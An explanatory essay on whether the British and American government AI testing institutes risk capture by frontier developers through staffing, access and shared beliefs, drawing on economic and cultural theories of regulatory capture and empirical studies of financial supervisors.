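# Cognitive capture of government AI safety bodies through staffing and reliance on developers

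## The government AI institutes and the charge of capture

Since 2023, governments have set up small expert bodies to test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Britain and the United States run the two best known. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed others, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. The companies that train the models, known as frontier developers, include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

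The testing bodies depend on AI companies. They recruit from them, get access to unreleased models only when a company agrees, and need technical knowledge that often exists nowhere else. Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. The same complaint has long been made in other industries, but the term is an odd fit here because the British and American bodies have never been regulators.

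### The British institute

The British institute began as something closer to an industrial project. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, meant to give Britain its own capabilities in large AI models and to spread their use. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces its shift toward safety. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met Sunak, discussed the risk of human extinction and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on it. In June the government turned the taskforce toward safety and put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned against a race to build ever stronger AI, in charge. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce and then, at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the AI Safety Institute, with a mandate to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden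 advances.

The institute took its current name, the AI Security Institute, in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told the chair of a Commons committee that the name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications. The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government broke up that department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the center of government. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reports that a minister told the Lords it would sit in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

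About 100 people work at the UK institute, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT counted more than 100 technical staff alone, and they had tested over 30 advanced models by then. Part of their work is red-teaming, or attacking a model's safeguards as a malicious user would. According to The Star, the red team once got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips after about six hours.

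The institute has no regulatory power and cannot compel anyone to act, and developers do not tell its researchers how they build and train their models. The government chose this arrangement. Sunak said before the summit that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. Labour then won the 2024 election on a promise of binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but had not delivered them when Ritchie and colleagues wrote a year later. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. The minister instead described its commitment to "rigorous, scientific research" (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

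The lack of power became visible in September 2026, when Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The White House soon took advantage of the same weakness. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that it asked OpenAI and Anthropic later that month to hold new models back from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. A British minister said in October that early access would continue.

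### The American center

The US Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence."

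NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* first describes the center's role as "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government. The center's other tasks include reaching voluntary agreements with developers, testing models for "demonstrable risks" in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, and assessing rival countries' systems. It is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which is an unusual task for a testing laboratory.

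The center has no more power than its British counterpart and seems to have less influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to the center. When the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the center had apparently tested the model in question days earlier, but a handful of senior officials and business leaders fought over the decision largely without it. By November 2026 the center had no permanent head, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

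### What the two bodies cost

Published comparisons of the American and British budgets appear to disagree. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the American center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure. Transformer puts the American budget at about $15 million and the British one at almost six times as much.

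The two comparisons differ almost entirely because they use different figures for the American budget. Congress appropriates $10 million a year for the center. The center also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings the annual total to $15 million. Eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million, so the British budget works out to roughly $80–90 million a year either way.

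The Star cites a third figure, £360 million (about $480 million) of government backing, without giving a period. At the implied yearly rate, that sum would last between five and six years, so it is probably a multi-year total. Comparing it with the American center's $10 million for a single year would make the gap look 48-fold. The Treasury has since announced another £120 million for the institute, also without giving a period (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American center, which would put the center at about thirty people.

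### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission. The Commission set it up in 2024 to enforce the parts of the AI Act that cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest duties fall on models that pose "systemic risk". The Act initially presumed this of any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a threshold that only a handful of models met when lawmakers proposed it. In 2025 the Commission counted more than 125 staff in the office, including lawyers and economists, with duties that go well beyond frontier models. Ritchie and colleagues note that Britain's first £100 million greatly exceeded what the EU had set aside for its equivalent.

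Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If companies captured the AI Office, researchers could look for the usual signs of capture, unenforced rules and unpaid fines. The British and American bodies have no such enforcement record to examine.

### What capture means for a body that makes no rules

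Regulatory capture happens when an industry's influence shifts a public body's decisions away from the public interest and toward the industry's own. Both halves have to be present. Influence that leaves decisions no worse may just be good advice. A bad decision that the industry had no hand in is a mistake, or a policy that somebody else wanted. (Theorists disagree about how the influence works: the economist George Stigler stressed material rewards, while the legal scholar James Kwak added shared identity and social ties.)

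Contact with companies is weak evidence of capture by itself. When the British red team breaks a model's safeguards, it tells the developer, which tries to fix the vulnerability and reports back. This contact is close, private and frequent, and it gives the public a safer product. It would become capture if the team dropped a finding, or stopped looking for findings of that kind, because the developer disliked it.

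The other half is harder, because people disagree about what the public interest is. US Senator Budd (2026) defended the American center partly by saying that its research "deepens America's AI competitive ecosystem". People who share that view will think the center is doing its job when it helps American developers, while people who want it to protect the public from those developers will see the same work as a sign of capture.

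A captured testing body would most obviously run soft tests. It might choose tasks that flatter the model, accept too little time, or describe a bad result in mild words. The British record is evidence against this crude form of capture. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, reports that staff found vulnerabilities in every system they tested. For certain kinds of malicious request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months apart from it. The report names neither model because it does not set out to "compare specific models or developers". Leaving out the names spares the developer of the weaker model, but it also avoids telling attackers which model to target, and the text alone does not show which consideration mattered.

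The British institute keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies. Some of this secrecy is plainly sensible, since a detailed account of how to extract a weapons recipe from a model is itself dangerous. A pattern of publishing flattering results and withholding embarrassing ones would be suspicious.

In June 2026 the American center received an order to pause public reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, says the order came from administration officials, who wanted the pause while they put a new executive order into effect. A nervous developer might welcome such a pause, but by August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Some of the center's public work has also continued, and NIST is taking comments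 until February 2027 on its draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. The public has lost something, but the evidence of industry influence, which the definition of capture also requires, is thin.

A government institute can also serve companies through its choice of research questions, even if its work on them is flawless. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, a critical response to the 2025 name change, the AI Now Institute interpreted the British institute's new partnership with a defense laboratory as a turn toward military and security uses of AI, just as developers were moving into that market. The British institute's agenda still extended beyond security, though, and its later publication covers political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots.

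The last possibility, that the institutes lend developers credibility, is the hardest to pin down because it can happen even if the testers do nothing wrong. Developers publish documents with their new models, and those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities that the British institute found. Readers learn about real faults, but they also learn that a government has examined the product, and some will take that as approval. If ministers then cite the testing as a reason to delay legislation, companies benefit, even though the tests were honest. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has praised the institute for moving "as quickly as a tech startup". One would expect a developer to say this about a competent tester, but also about one that caused it little trouble.

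### The charge and the reply

Put together, the charge does not need anybody to be corrupt. Three chief executives helped persuade a prime minister that their technology called for government attention, and what they got was a laboratory with no power over them. Former employees of their companies work in it. It sees what the companies choose to show, and they can stop showing it, as Anthropic did in September 2026. Staff who want next year's models have a reason not to give offense, and staff who learned the field inside these companies may not notice which questions they have stopped asking. Parliament, meanwhile, has had trouble getting a meeting: the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that a request it made in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. (The government was dismantling the institute's parent department at the time, which may be the whole explanation.)

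Defenders of the institutes reply that a body must understand frontier models to protect anyone. Officials who cannot run their own tests have to believe what the developer tells them, which makes them easier to capture. Most people who can run such tests work for developers or could. The British institute pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and many of its staff have turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. A ban on hiring from the industry would leave it with few people able to do the job.

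The best evidence for this comes from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos but held it back from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. According to Wiggin's *Cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses*, it judged the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any before it. Without its own experts, the government would have had only Anthropic's word for what the model could do. Ministers passed the warning on to business leaders on April 15 in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026).

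That answers the claim that such a body is useless. It is a weaker answer to the claim of capture, because the institute and the developer agreed about Mythos. Anthropic had already said publicly that its model was dangerous, so confirmation from a government laboratory did the company no further harm. A finding that a developer wanted to deny would be a much better test of the institute's independence.

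## Theories of capture, from material incentives to shared beliefs

Suppose a government tester finds a fault that a developer wants to deny, and the published report is milder than the evidence. An economist would look for a reward, such as a job or a political favor. But the tester may have had only the developer's data to work from, or may have come to see the fault as the developer does, without being bribed or deceived. Engstrom (2013), writing in a law journal, calls this last possibility the "creeping colonization of ideas" and contrasts it with the classic account, in which well-organized interests beat badly organized ones.

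Evidence that settles one of these suspicions often has no bearing on the others. For example, proof that the tester never wanted an industry job would do little to show that the tester's judgment was sound.

### A market for regulation

The economic theory of capture dates to 1971, when George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is usually acquired by an industry and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Readers have identified the article with "regulatory capture" ever since, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in it. Stigler had come to the subject through a study of electricity companies with Claire Friedland. According to ProMarket (2022), they found no evidence that regulation had lowered prices for consumers. This suggested that regulation might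 be benefiting someone else.

Stigler treated regulation as a good with buyers and sellers. The buyers are industries, which want regulation because the state can force people to do things, which no company can. An industry can ask the state for a cash subsidy, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products (such as margarine, for butter producers), or fixed prices. The sellers are politicians, who need votes and resources to win elections, both of which an industry can supply.

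Voters often do not stop this, even though the public loses more than the industry gains, because each household loses too little to make acting worthwhile. In an invented example, a rule costs each of 5 million households $12 over its lifetime, or $60 million in total, and earns ten firms $5 million each, or $50 million. The other $10 million benefits no one, because people go without things they would have bought at a lower price. A household that spends an hour learning about the rule and writing to its representative, and values that hour at $20, loses $8 even if its letter kills the rule. A firm can spend $1 million defending the rule and still come out $4 million ahead, so the representative hears from the ten firms and almost nobody else.

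Elections do not correct this very well, because voters choose between whole packages of policies every few years. A politician who refuses favors to ten industries makes ten determined enemies. The people each refusal helps will barely notice it, so the refusals win too little support to build a majority.

The example also shows why an industry might prefer a rule to cash. If the government handed over $50 million, ten more firms might enter the industry to claim a share, and each firm's portion would fall to $2.5 million. A rule that keeps newcomers out protects the existing firms' gain. Stigler thought this was why American oil companies had import quotas, which cost the country at least $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to them. He hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. One of his examples was the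 Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let in any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

Stigler's best statistical evidence concerns trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight, and the railroads, which were losing business to them, had an interest in strict limits. Stigler reasoned that the limits should be looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances (on which trucks were weak competitors), and where the roads were good. All three expectations held for four-wheel trucks, and together they accounted for half of the variation between states. The fit was about half as good for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana favored the railroads more openly, allowing 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railroad station but only 7,000 on a truck that served two or more and so competed with the trains.

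A second test, on the dates when states began to license eleven occupations, went less well. Fewer than half of the estimated effects were statistically significant, and Stigler admitted that the results were not robust.

Economists had long criticized the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, for favoring the railroads. He compared this to criticizing a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that reformers would achieve nothing by preaching to the commissioners as long as the commission's political support and the commissioners' own rewards came from the railroads.

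### A regulator who pleases both sides

A theory in which industries buy regulation has trouble explaining why they do not always get what they want from regulators. Sam Peltzman tried to solve this problem in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). He observed that in Stigler's model, many groups bid for the state's favor and only one wins. In Peltzman's own model, the regulator divides the benefits among groups.

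The regulator wants to maximize political support, *M*, which depends on the price consumers pay, *p*, and on the industry's profit, π. The change in support when the price rises slightly, *M*<sub>p</sub>, is negative, and the change when profit rises slightly, *M*<sub>π</sub>, is positive.

The regulator cannot set price and profit separately, because the price determines the profit. As the price climbs above cost, profit π(*p*) rises until it peaks at the price a monopolist would charge. Beyond that point it falls, because too many customers leave. Putting this into the support function gives *M*(*p*, π(*p*)). A small price increase now affects support twice. It angers consumers, which is worth *M*<sub>p</sub>, and it changes profit by π′(*p*), which is worth *M*<sub>π</sub> · π′(*p*). At the regulator's best price the two effects cancel:

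*M*<sub>p</sub> + *M*<sub>π</sub> · π′(*p*) = 0

Since *M*<sub>p</sub> is negative and *M*<sub>π</sub> positive, π′(*p*) must be positive. Profit is therefore still rising at the chosen price, so the price must be below the monopoly level. At the monopoly price, a small cut barely reduces the industry's profit and pleases every customer, so a politician gains by making it. By the same logic, the regulator will lower the price all the way to cost only if the industry's support is worth nothing to the regulator.

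For illustration, suppose customers buy 12 − *p* units and each unit costs 2 to make, so that π = (*p* − 2)(12 − *p*). A monopolist would charge 7 and earn 25. Suppose also that each unit of profit gains the regulator one unit of support, and each unit added to the price loses four. The condition becomes −4 + (14 − 2*p*) = 0, so the regulator sets a price of 5 and the industry earns 21. If consumers get angrier and each unit added to the price loses six units of support, the price drops to 4 and profit to 16.

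Peltzman's model predicted that regulators would favor producers more in a depression and consumers more in a boom. They would also pass part of any rise in costs on to consumers to cushion the industry. Politicians would gain least from regulating an industry that already has a few large firms and a price somewhere between cost and the monopoly price, because that price is already close to what they would choose. Frontier AI has a few large firms, but little follows directly from this because nobody is proposing to regulate the price of chatbots. Peltzman also noted that Stigler and Friedland's electricity data showed more benefit from regulation than their reputation suggests. By Stigler and Friedland's own estimate, regulation had no effect on rates in 1912 but lowered them by about 10 percent in 1937.

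The model also applies to a testing body if the laxity of its tests replaces the price. Laxer tests benefit developers by saving money and time, up to the point where a dangerous product drives customers away, but the government loses some public support. A government seeking support would therefore want tests a little stricter than developers would choose. This makes capture harder to spot, because an institute that sometimes annoys developers may be independent, or may be serving them as far as public opinion allows.

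Testers do not run for office, so the pressure would have to come through the ministers and legislators who fund them, or through the testers' own career prospects. Peltzman mentioned that a fuller model could include jobs for former regulators among the things a regulator values directly, but he left them out of the model he solved.

### Closed doors and weak rules

In Stigler's theory, firms want the state to keep rivals out. An AI version might be a license to train large models that requires tests only the existing frontier developers could afford. Critics of the British and American institutes mostly complain of the opposite, that the rules are too weak or do not exist.

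Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this second kind "corrosive" capture, in which firms make the rules or their enforcement weaker than the law intended or the public interest requires. They think most of the cases that have caused alarm in recent decades are of this kind and have little in common with what worried Stigler. Firms may also find it easier to organize for weaker rules than for barriers to entry, because lighter rules save money for the whole industry, whereas a barrier to entry usually hurts some of the weaker firms already inside.

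The arithmetic of the ten firms and the 5 million households applies equally to removing a rule and creating one. When a rule is removed, a few developers save a lot and everyone else bears a little more risk. It is less clear how to apply the idea of corrosion when Parliament and Congress have never passed the rule. Without a statute, a critic has to judge the institutes' work against the public interest, a standard that is much easier to dispute.

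A company's public position does not show which kind of capture it seeks, if either. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a workplace rule on cotton dust after they had paid to comply with it, and he inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule could have lasted because of inertia, because American institutions make any policy hard to change, or because the public liked it. A frontier developer's request for mandatory testing is open to the same range of interpretations.

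### Information capture

Economic capture works only on officials who respond to rewards. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how industry can dominate an agency even when its staff are determined to resist.

American law requires an agency writing a rule to consider all the comments it receives, and sets no limit on their length or number. An industry with money can send letters, technical memoranda, formal comments and petitions for years, and can threaten to sue over any point the agency neglects. Public interest groups have to read all of it to respond. As the material accumulates, taking part becomes more expensive, and the issues become too obscure to explain to donors or journalists. Of ninety federal standards for toxic air pollution that Wagner and her colleagues checked, only about 15 percent had been mentioned in a major newspaper.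 Eventually the groups drop out, which leaves the agency with a one-sided record and industry as the only critic able to sue.

Wagner argues that incentives alone can produce this without anyone planning it, because each company has good reason to add one more document to the record. She blames the law for not making participants filter what they submit.

Wagner's theory fits the AI institutes only in part. They make no rules, so no statute forces them to read a developer's filings, and a developer would gain little from flooding them with documents. NIST's consultation on its draft guidance for measuring AI assistance is closer to the setting she describes, but the guidance is voluntary. AI companies have more to gain from withholding information. Wagner counts secrecy as an information cost too, though she writes mainly about flooding. An institute that never learns how a developer trained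 its model can reason well and still reach a conclusion that suits the developer, because the developer holds the facts that would change that conclusion.

Cognitive capture is harder to correct than information capture. At least in principle, information capture can be corrected fairly directly, because officials who are missing a fact will change their view when somebody gives it to them.

### From osmosis to mechanisms

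The idea that officials drift toward an industry's outlook is more than a century old. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected it to take the "business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Scholars have long quoted this letter as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested observer expected this to happen.

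The modern term comes largely from the financial crisis. In 2008 the economist Willem Buiter told a conference of central bankers that the Federal Reserve suffered from "cognitive regulatory capture". *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) quotes him as saying that officials had absorbed the industry's aims and outlook "as if by osmosis". The Fed had cut its main interest rate by 3.25 percentage points in under a year, including 0.75 points at an unscheduled meeting in January 2008 after share prices fell in Europe. To Buiter, the cuts looked like the decisions of people who had adopted Wall Street's fears. But falling share prices can also signal a weaker economy, and a central bank with no sympathy for bankers might have cut rates as well. Buiter knew this but thought the Fed had gone further than a weaker economy could explain.

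A lack of information does not fully explain what happened at the Fed, because officials gave little weight to a warning they had heard. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, a leading finance scholar, argued at the Fed's main policy conference that deregulation was making the financial system less stable. The Fed's vice chair and a former Treasury secretary criticized him strongly, and Kwak notes that policy did not change.

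Kwak tried to replace the metaphor of "osmosis" with mechanisms. He uses the term "cultural capture" for a process in which officials move toward an industry's positions because of how they see themselves, whom they look up to and whom they know. The result is cognitive capture, in which officials sincerely see problems as the industry does.

He starts with identity. People trust members of their own group more, even when the group means almost nothing. In one experiment, Swiss army officer trainees trusted men in their own platoon more than men in another, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. Bank regulators and bankers shared more than a random assignment, since people often moved between the two jobs. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial company. An executive there introduced himself to a man from the company's own regulator,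 mistaking him for one of the agency's staff, and the man replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Status, by contrast, can influence even officials who do not feel they belong to the industry. In another experiment, researchers labeled some people "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores but in fact more or less at random, and those people got better offers in a bargaining game. Finance before the crisis had wealth, glamour and Nobel laureates. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics of a new risk model still knew which side the famous economists supported.

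The third channel is relationships, since it is harder to act against someone you will see again next week. A blogger whom the US Treasury had invited to a briefing wrote afterwards that he had come away with more sympathy for the officials and so had "been corrupted, a little". Kwak adds that the only material benefit on offer was cookies. This pressure could help any group that turns up regularly, but industry can afford to turn up most. The head of one American financial regulator said in 2011 that probably more than 90 percent of 475 recent meetings had been with large institutions or corporations.

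Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where officials resemble people in the industry and know many of them, where the industry has high status and a social purpose that officials can share, and where the issues are technical and the benefits of each policy are uncertain. Frontier AI fits this description closely, since testers and developers come from the same small field.

Even so, it is unclear which group an AI tester would identify with. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, which attracts people who already want to protect the environment. Someone who joins an AI institute out of fear of the technology may feel close to a developer's safety researchers and distant from its sales department. That would still bias the tester toward the safety researchers' view of which risks matter, but the bias would suit the company only where their view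 suited it.

The experiments also use artificial games with small sums, unlike regulators' actual work. They show that identifying with a group can sway people, which few would deny, but they don't measure how much it swayed bank supervisors, let alone AI testers. Researchers have only recently tried to measure how strongly supervisors identify with the firms they oversee.

### How unequal trust changes a risk estimate

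A made-up example shows what these channels could do to a judgment. An official has to estimate the chance that a new model will give serious help to criminals. People in the industry put it at 2 percent and outside experts at 10 percent. The official cannot work it out alone and takes a weighted average. If the industry's view gets a weight of 0.8 and the outsiders' view 0.2, the estimate is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

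With equal weights, the estimated risk would be 6 percent. If the government demands extra safeguards whenever the estimate exceeds 5 percent, whether the developer has to add them depends only on the weights. The official has not lied or accepted any favors.

An official who trusts everyone equally, but talks to eight company engineers for every two independent researchers, will still arrive at 3.6 percent. Identity and status affect how much weight the official gives each person, while relationships affect how many people from each group the official hears from.

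The estimate of 3.6 percent could still be the more accurate one. If the true risk is 2 percent, the official who leaned toward the industry is off by 1.6 points and the even-handed one by 4. Developers know their own models better than anyone, which is a good reason to listen to them, but they also have the most to lose from a high estimate. The weights are a problem if they come from familiarity or prestige rather than from how often each side has been right. For most of the risks that AI institutes study, neither side has much of a record.

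### The burden of proof

Because there are so many routes to capture, one can find it almost anywhere. Carpenter and Moss think scholars have done so, and they trace the habit to Stigler, who held that one should infer the true purpose of a regulation from its effects. Since every regulation makes somebody richer, a researcher who looks for people who gained will always find some, and can then conclude that they must have arranged the regulation.

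Carpenter and Moss ask three things of anyone who alleges capture. First, the accuser should define the public interest specifically enough for others to challenge and refute the definition. Second, the accuser should provide evidence that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. Third, the accuser should show that the industry acted, intended the shift, and had enough effect to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited is not enough. Their definition also requires that the shift happen "consistently or repeatedly", so a single lenient report would not qualify.

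This standard is very hard to meet. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the American case that comes closest, but even there they find industry action hard to prove. They accept that their standard will miss some real capture, because they believe false alarms are the more common error.

The case that opens Kwak's chapter shows how much the standard excludes. In 1992 a Californian named Barbara Smiley sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. While the case was in progress, the bank's main federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which put Citibank beyond the reach of California's law. Twenty-five states backed Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. Kwak acknowledges that the rule, though it looks like capture, has other possible explanations. A single national rule might have made credit cheaper for everyone, and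 the regulator might simply have thought this was the correct reading of the statute. It is therefore disputable whether the rule went against the public interest and whether the industry's efforts had any influence on it.

The requirement of intent is especially hard to meet for cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss count even a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately worked to bring it about for their own gain. Some cases could meet that definition. If a developer's internal plan said to befriend the testers, invite them to retreats and get them to think of themselves as partners, the plan would be written evidence of intent. But an institute could also hire from developers because nobody else had the skills. Its new staff would bring their old assumptions with them, and its reports would become gentler without any company trying to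 influence them. Under the strict definition, that institute would be biased but not captured. Kwak concedes that what he describes is not necessarily capture in the volume's sense.

Requiring intent seems sensible before accusing a company of misconduct, but it is too strict for judging an institute, because the public gets the same lenient report whether or not the influence was deliberate. The broader definition, which includes unintended industry influence, suits that purpose better, but it also makes capture easier to allege. Anyone who uses it should therefore be more careful with the other requirements, and be able to say which decision would have gone differently if the officials had come from different backgrounds or dealt with different people.

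Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. A public body is weakly captured if industry influence reduces the good it does but the public is still better off with it than without it. Capture is strong when the public would be better off if the body were abolished or replaced entirely. If an independent institute would be worth 100 to the public, one that industry influence reduced to 60 would be weakly captured, and one reduced to −10 would be strongly captured. Because the test is how the public fares, even officials who served only the industry would count as weakly captured if their work did some net good.

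By this measure, a testing body with no powers would be hard to capture strongly. It cannot shut out a competitor or impose pointless costs on anyone. Apart from spending its budget and drawing experts away from other work, it can do serious harm mainly by giving false reassurance that leads a government to put off a law it would otherwise have passed, or a hospital to buy a system it would otherwise have avoided. That harm could be large, but critics who think it has already happened need to show that the government would have acted if the institute had not existed.

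### Capture or conviction

The rival explanation that is hardest to rule out is that officials hold industry-friendly views because they find them convincing. Kwak acknowledges that in most cases it will be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, since people always have several reasons for what they believe, and social pressure works best on behalf of ideas that are plausible anyway. Bank deregulation, for example, had serious academic support, and conservative think tanks promoted it. Voters also elected presidents who opposed regulation, and those presidents appointed officials who had opposed it long before they met any lobbyists in Washington. Kwak concludes only that cultural capture probably "lent a helping hand".

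Regulators have always had friends and admired successful people, so these habits alone cannot explain why policy changed when it did. Kwak points to things that did change, including more complicated financial products, more lobbying money and a widening pay gap between banks and agencies. Explaining why any other body changed course when it did also requires something besides these permanent habits.

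Officials can hold sincere beliefs that are shaped by self-interest, because people tend to adjust their beliefs to fit what they do. An official who wants to protect the public but also hopes to work for a bank can resolve the conflict by concluding that free markets protect the public best. Kwak uses this to argue that cultural and economic capture often reinforce each other. Interviewing officials about their motives therefore will not distinguish the two.

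Some evidence could still help distinguish conviction from capture, such as whether officials held their views before they had much contact with the industry, and whether those with more contact hold them more strongly. The most useful cases are those in which an official's ideology conflicts with the industry's interests. Someone who believes in free markets on principle should oppose a subsidy for AI developers as readily as a safety rule. An official who opposes the rule but welcomes the subsidy has some other reason, perhaps the industry's interests or a wish to beat China.

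### What to expect of a captured AI institute

If economic capture shapes an AI institute, its decisions should depend on the rewards on offer. Testers who hope to join a developer should go easier on it than colleagues with no such plans, and the companies that hire most should get the gentlest treatment. In Stigler's original version, the institute would also help incumbents, for example by promoting tests that only the largest companies could afford. It would count against the theory if testers who later joined a developer had been as hard on it as everyone else, or if the institute published a damaging result about a company that was then offering the government a large investment.

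If Peltzman is right, the institute's strictness should change with politics. It should become stricter after a public scandal, even if the testers learned nothing new about the models, and more lenient when the industry is in trouble. An institute that changed its standards only when the technical evidence changed would not fit his account well. Finding that the institute sometimes pleases developers and sometimes annoys them would not show whether his account is correct, because an honest regulator does that too.

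An institute subject to information capture should be reliable on what it can test for itself, such as whether a safeguard breaks under attack, and too trusting where it has only the developer's account, such as how the company trained the model. Better access should then change its conclusions. If testers' views stayed the same after they got full access, missing information probably hadn't shaped those views. An institute would also be resisting this kind of capture if it stated plainly what it had been unable to check, whatever the developer withheld.

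Cognitive capture is the hardest of these theories to test. The British institute's record of finding vulnerabilities in every system is little evidence either way, because developers also want to find holes in their safeguards. The theory concerns questions that both sides overlook and risks that both consider too remote to study. One would expect captured staff to give the industry's answers in private as well as in public, even when they have full access to the data and no plans to leave government. They should also find the same claim more convincing when it comes from a developer than from an outside critic.

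Agreement with developers is weak evidence of capture, since former company engineers may rate a risk as low because they understand the model. Comparing officials with the same technical knowledge but different career backgrounds would be more informative. If those from industry and those from universities gave similar estimates from the same results and asked for the same follow-up tests, it would be hard to argue that hiring from developers had skewed the institute's judgment. However, the universities could still have picked up their assumptions from the same companies.

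## Studies of regulators in other industries

Economists and social scientists have looked for capture among bank supervisors, patent examiners and nursing-home inspectors, fields with enough officials and decisions for statistical study. Some compare officials who came from the industry with colleagues who did not. Others examine how officials who later left for industry jobs had treated the firms that hired them.

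### Supervisors who used to work in finance

About half of the financial supervisors in the Netherlands come from the financial industry. In *I just cannot get you out of my head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014) asked whether these supervisors still think of themselves as part of it. Their anonymous survey covered 254 supervisors at the Dutch central bank (where both authors worked), which oversees the financial health of banks, insurers and pension funds, and at the agency that oversees the same companies' conduct.

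Staff rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with six statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". The average was 3.2, so the typical supervisor leaned toward disagreeing. But those who had worked in finance longer identified with it more, by 0.18 standard deviations for every extra 6.4 years (one standard deviation). Stronger identification was associated with worse performance at work, with a coefficient of −0.17.

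Both effects are small, and the chain that joins them is smaller still. Multiplying them gives

0.18 × (−0.17) ≈ −0.03

Six extra years in finance were associated, through identification with the financial sector, with a drop in performance of about 0.03 standard deviations, or about 0.02 points on the survey's seven-point scale. Veltrop and de Haan found that this indirect effect was statistically significant, but they found no significant overall correlation between years in finance and performance.

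Their more encouraging result concerns professional identity, which they measured with statements such as "Being a supervisor is an important part of who I am". If *P* is the strength of someone's professional identity, in standard deviations above or below the average, the effect of identifying with the financial sector on performance was

−0.20 + 0.17*P*

Feeling attached to the financial sector had an effect of −0.37 on job performance among people whose identification with the supervisor role was one standard deviation below average. Among those one standard deviation above average, the effect was −0.03, so they could feel attached to the sector and still do their jobs practically as well.

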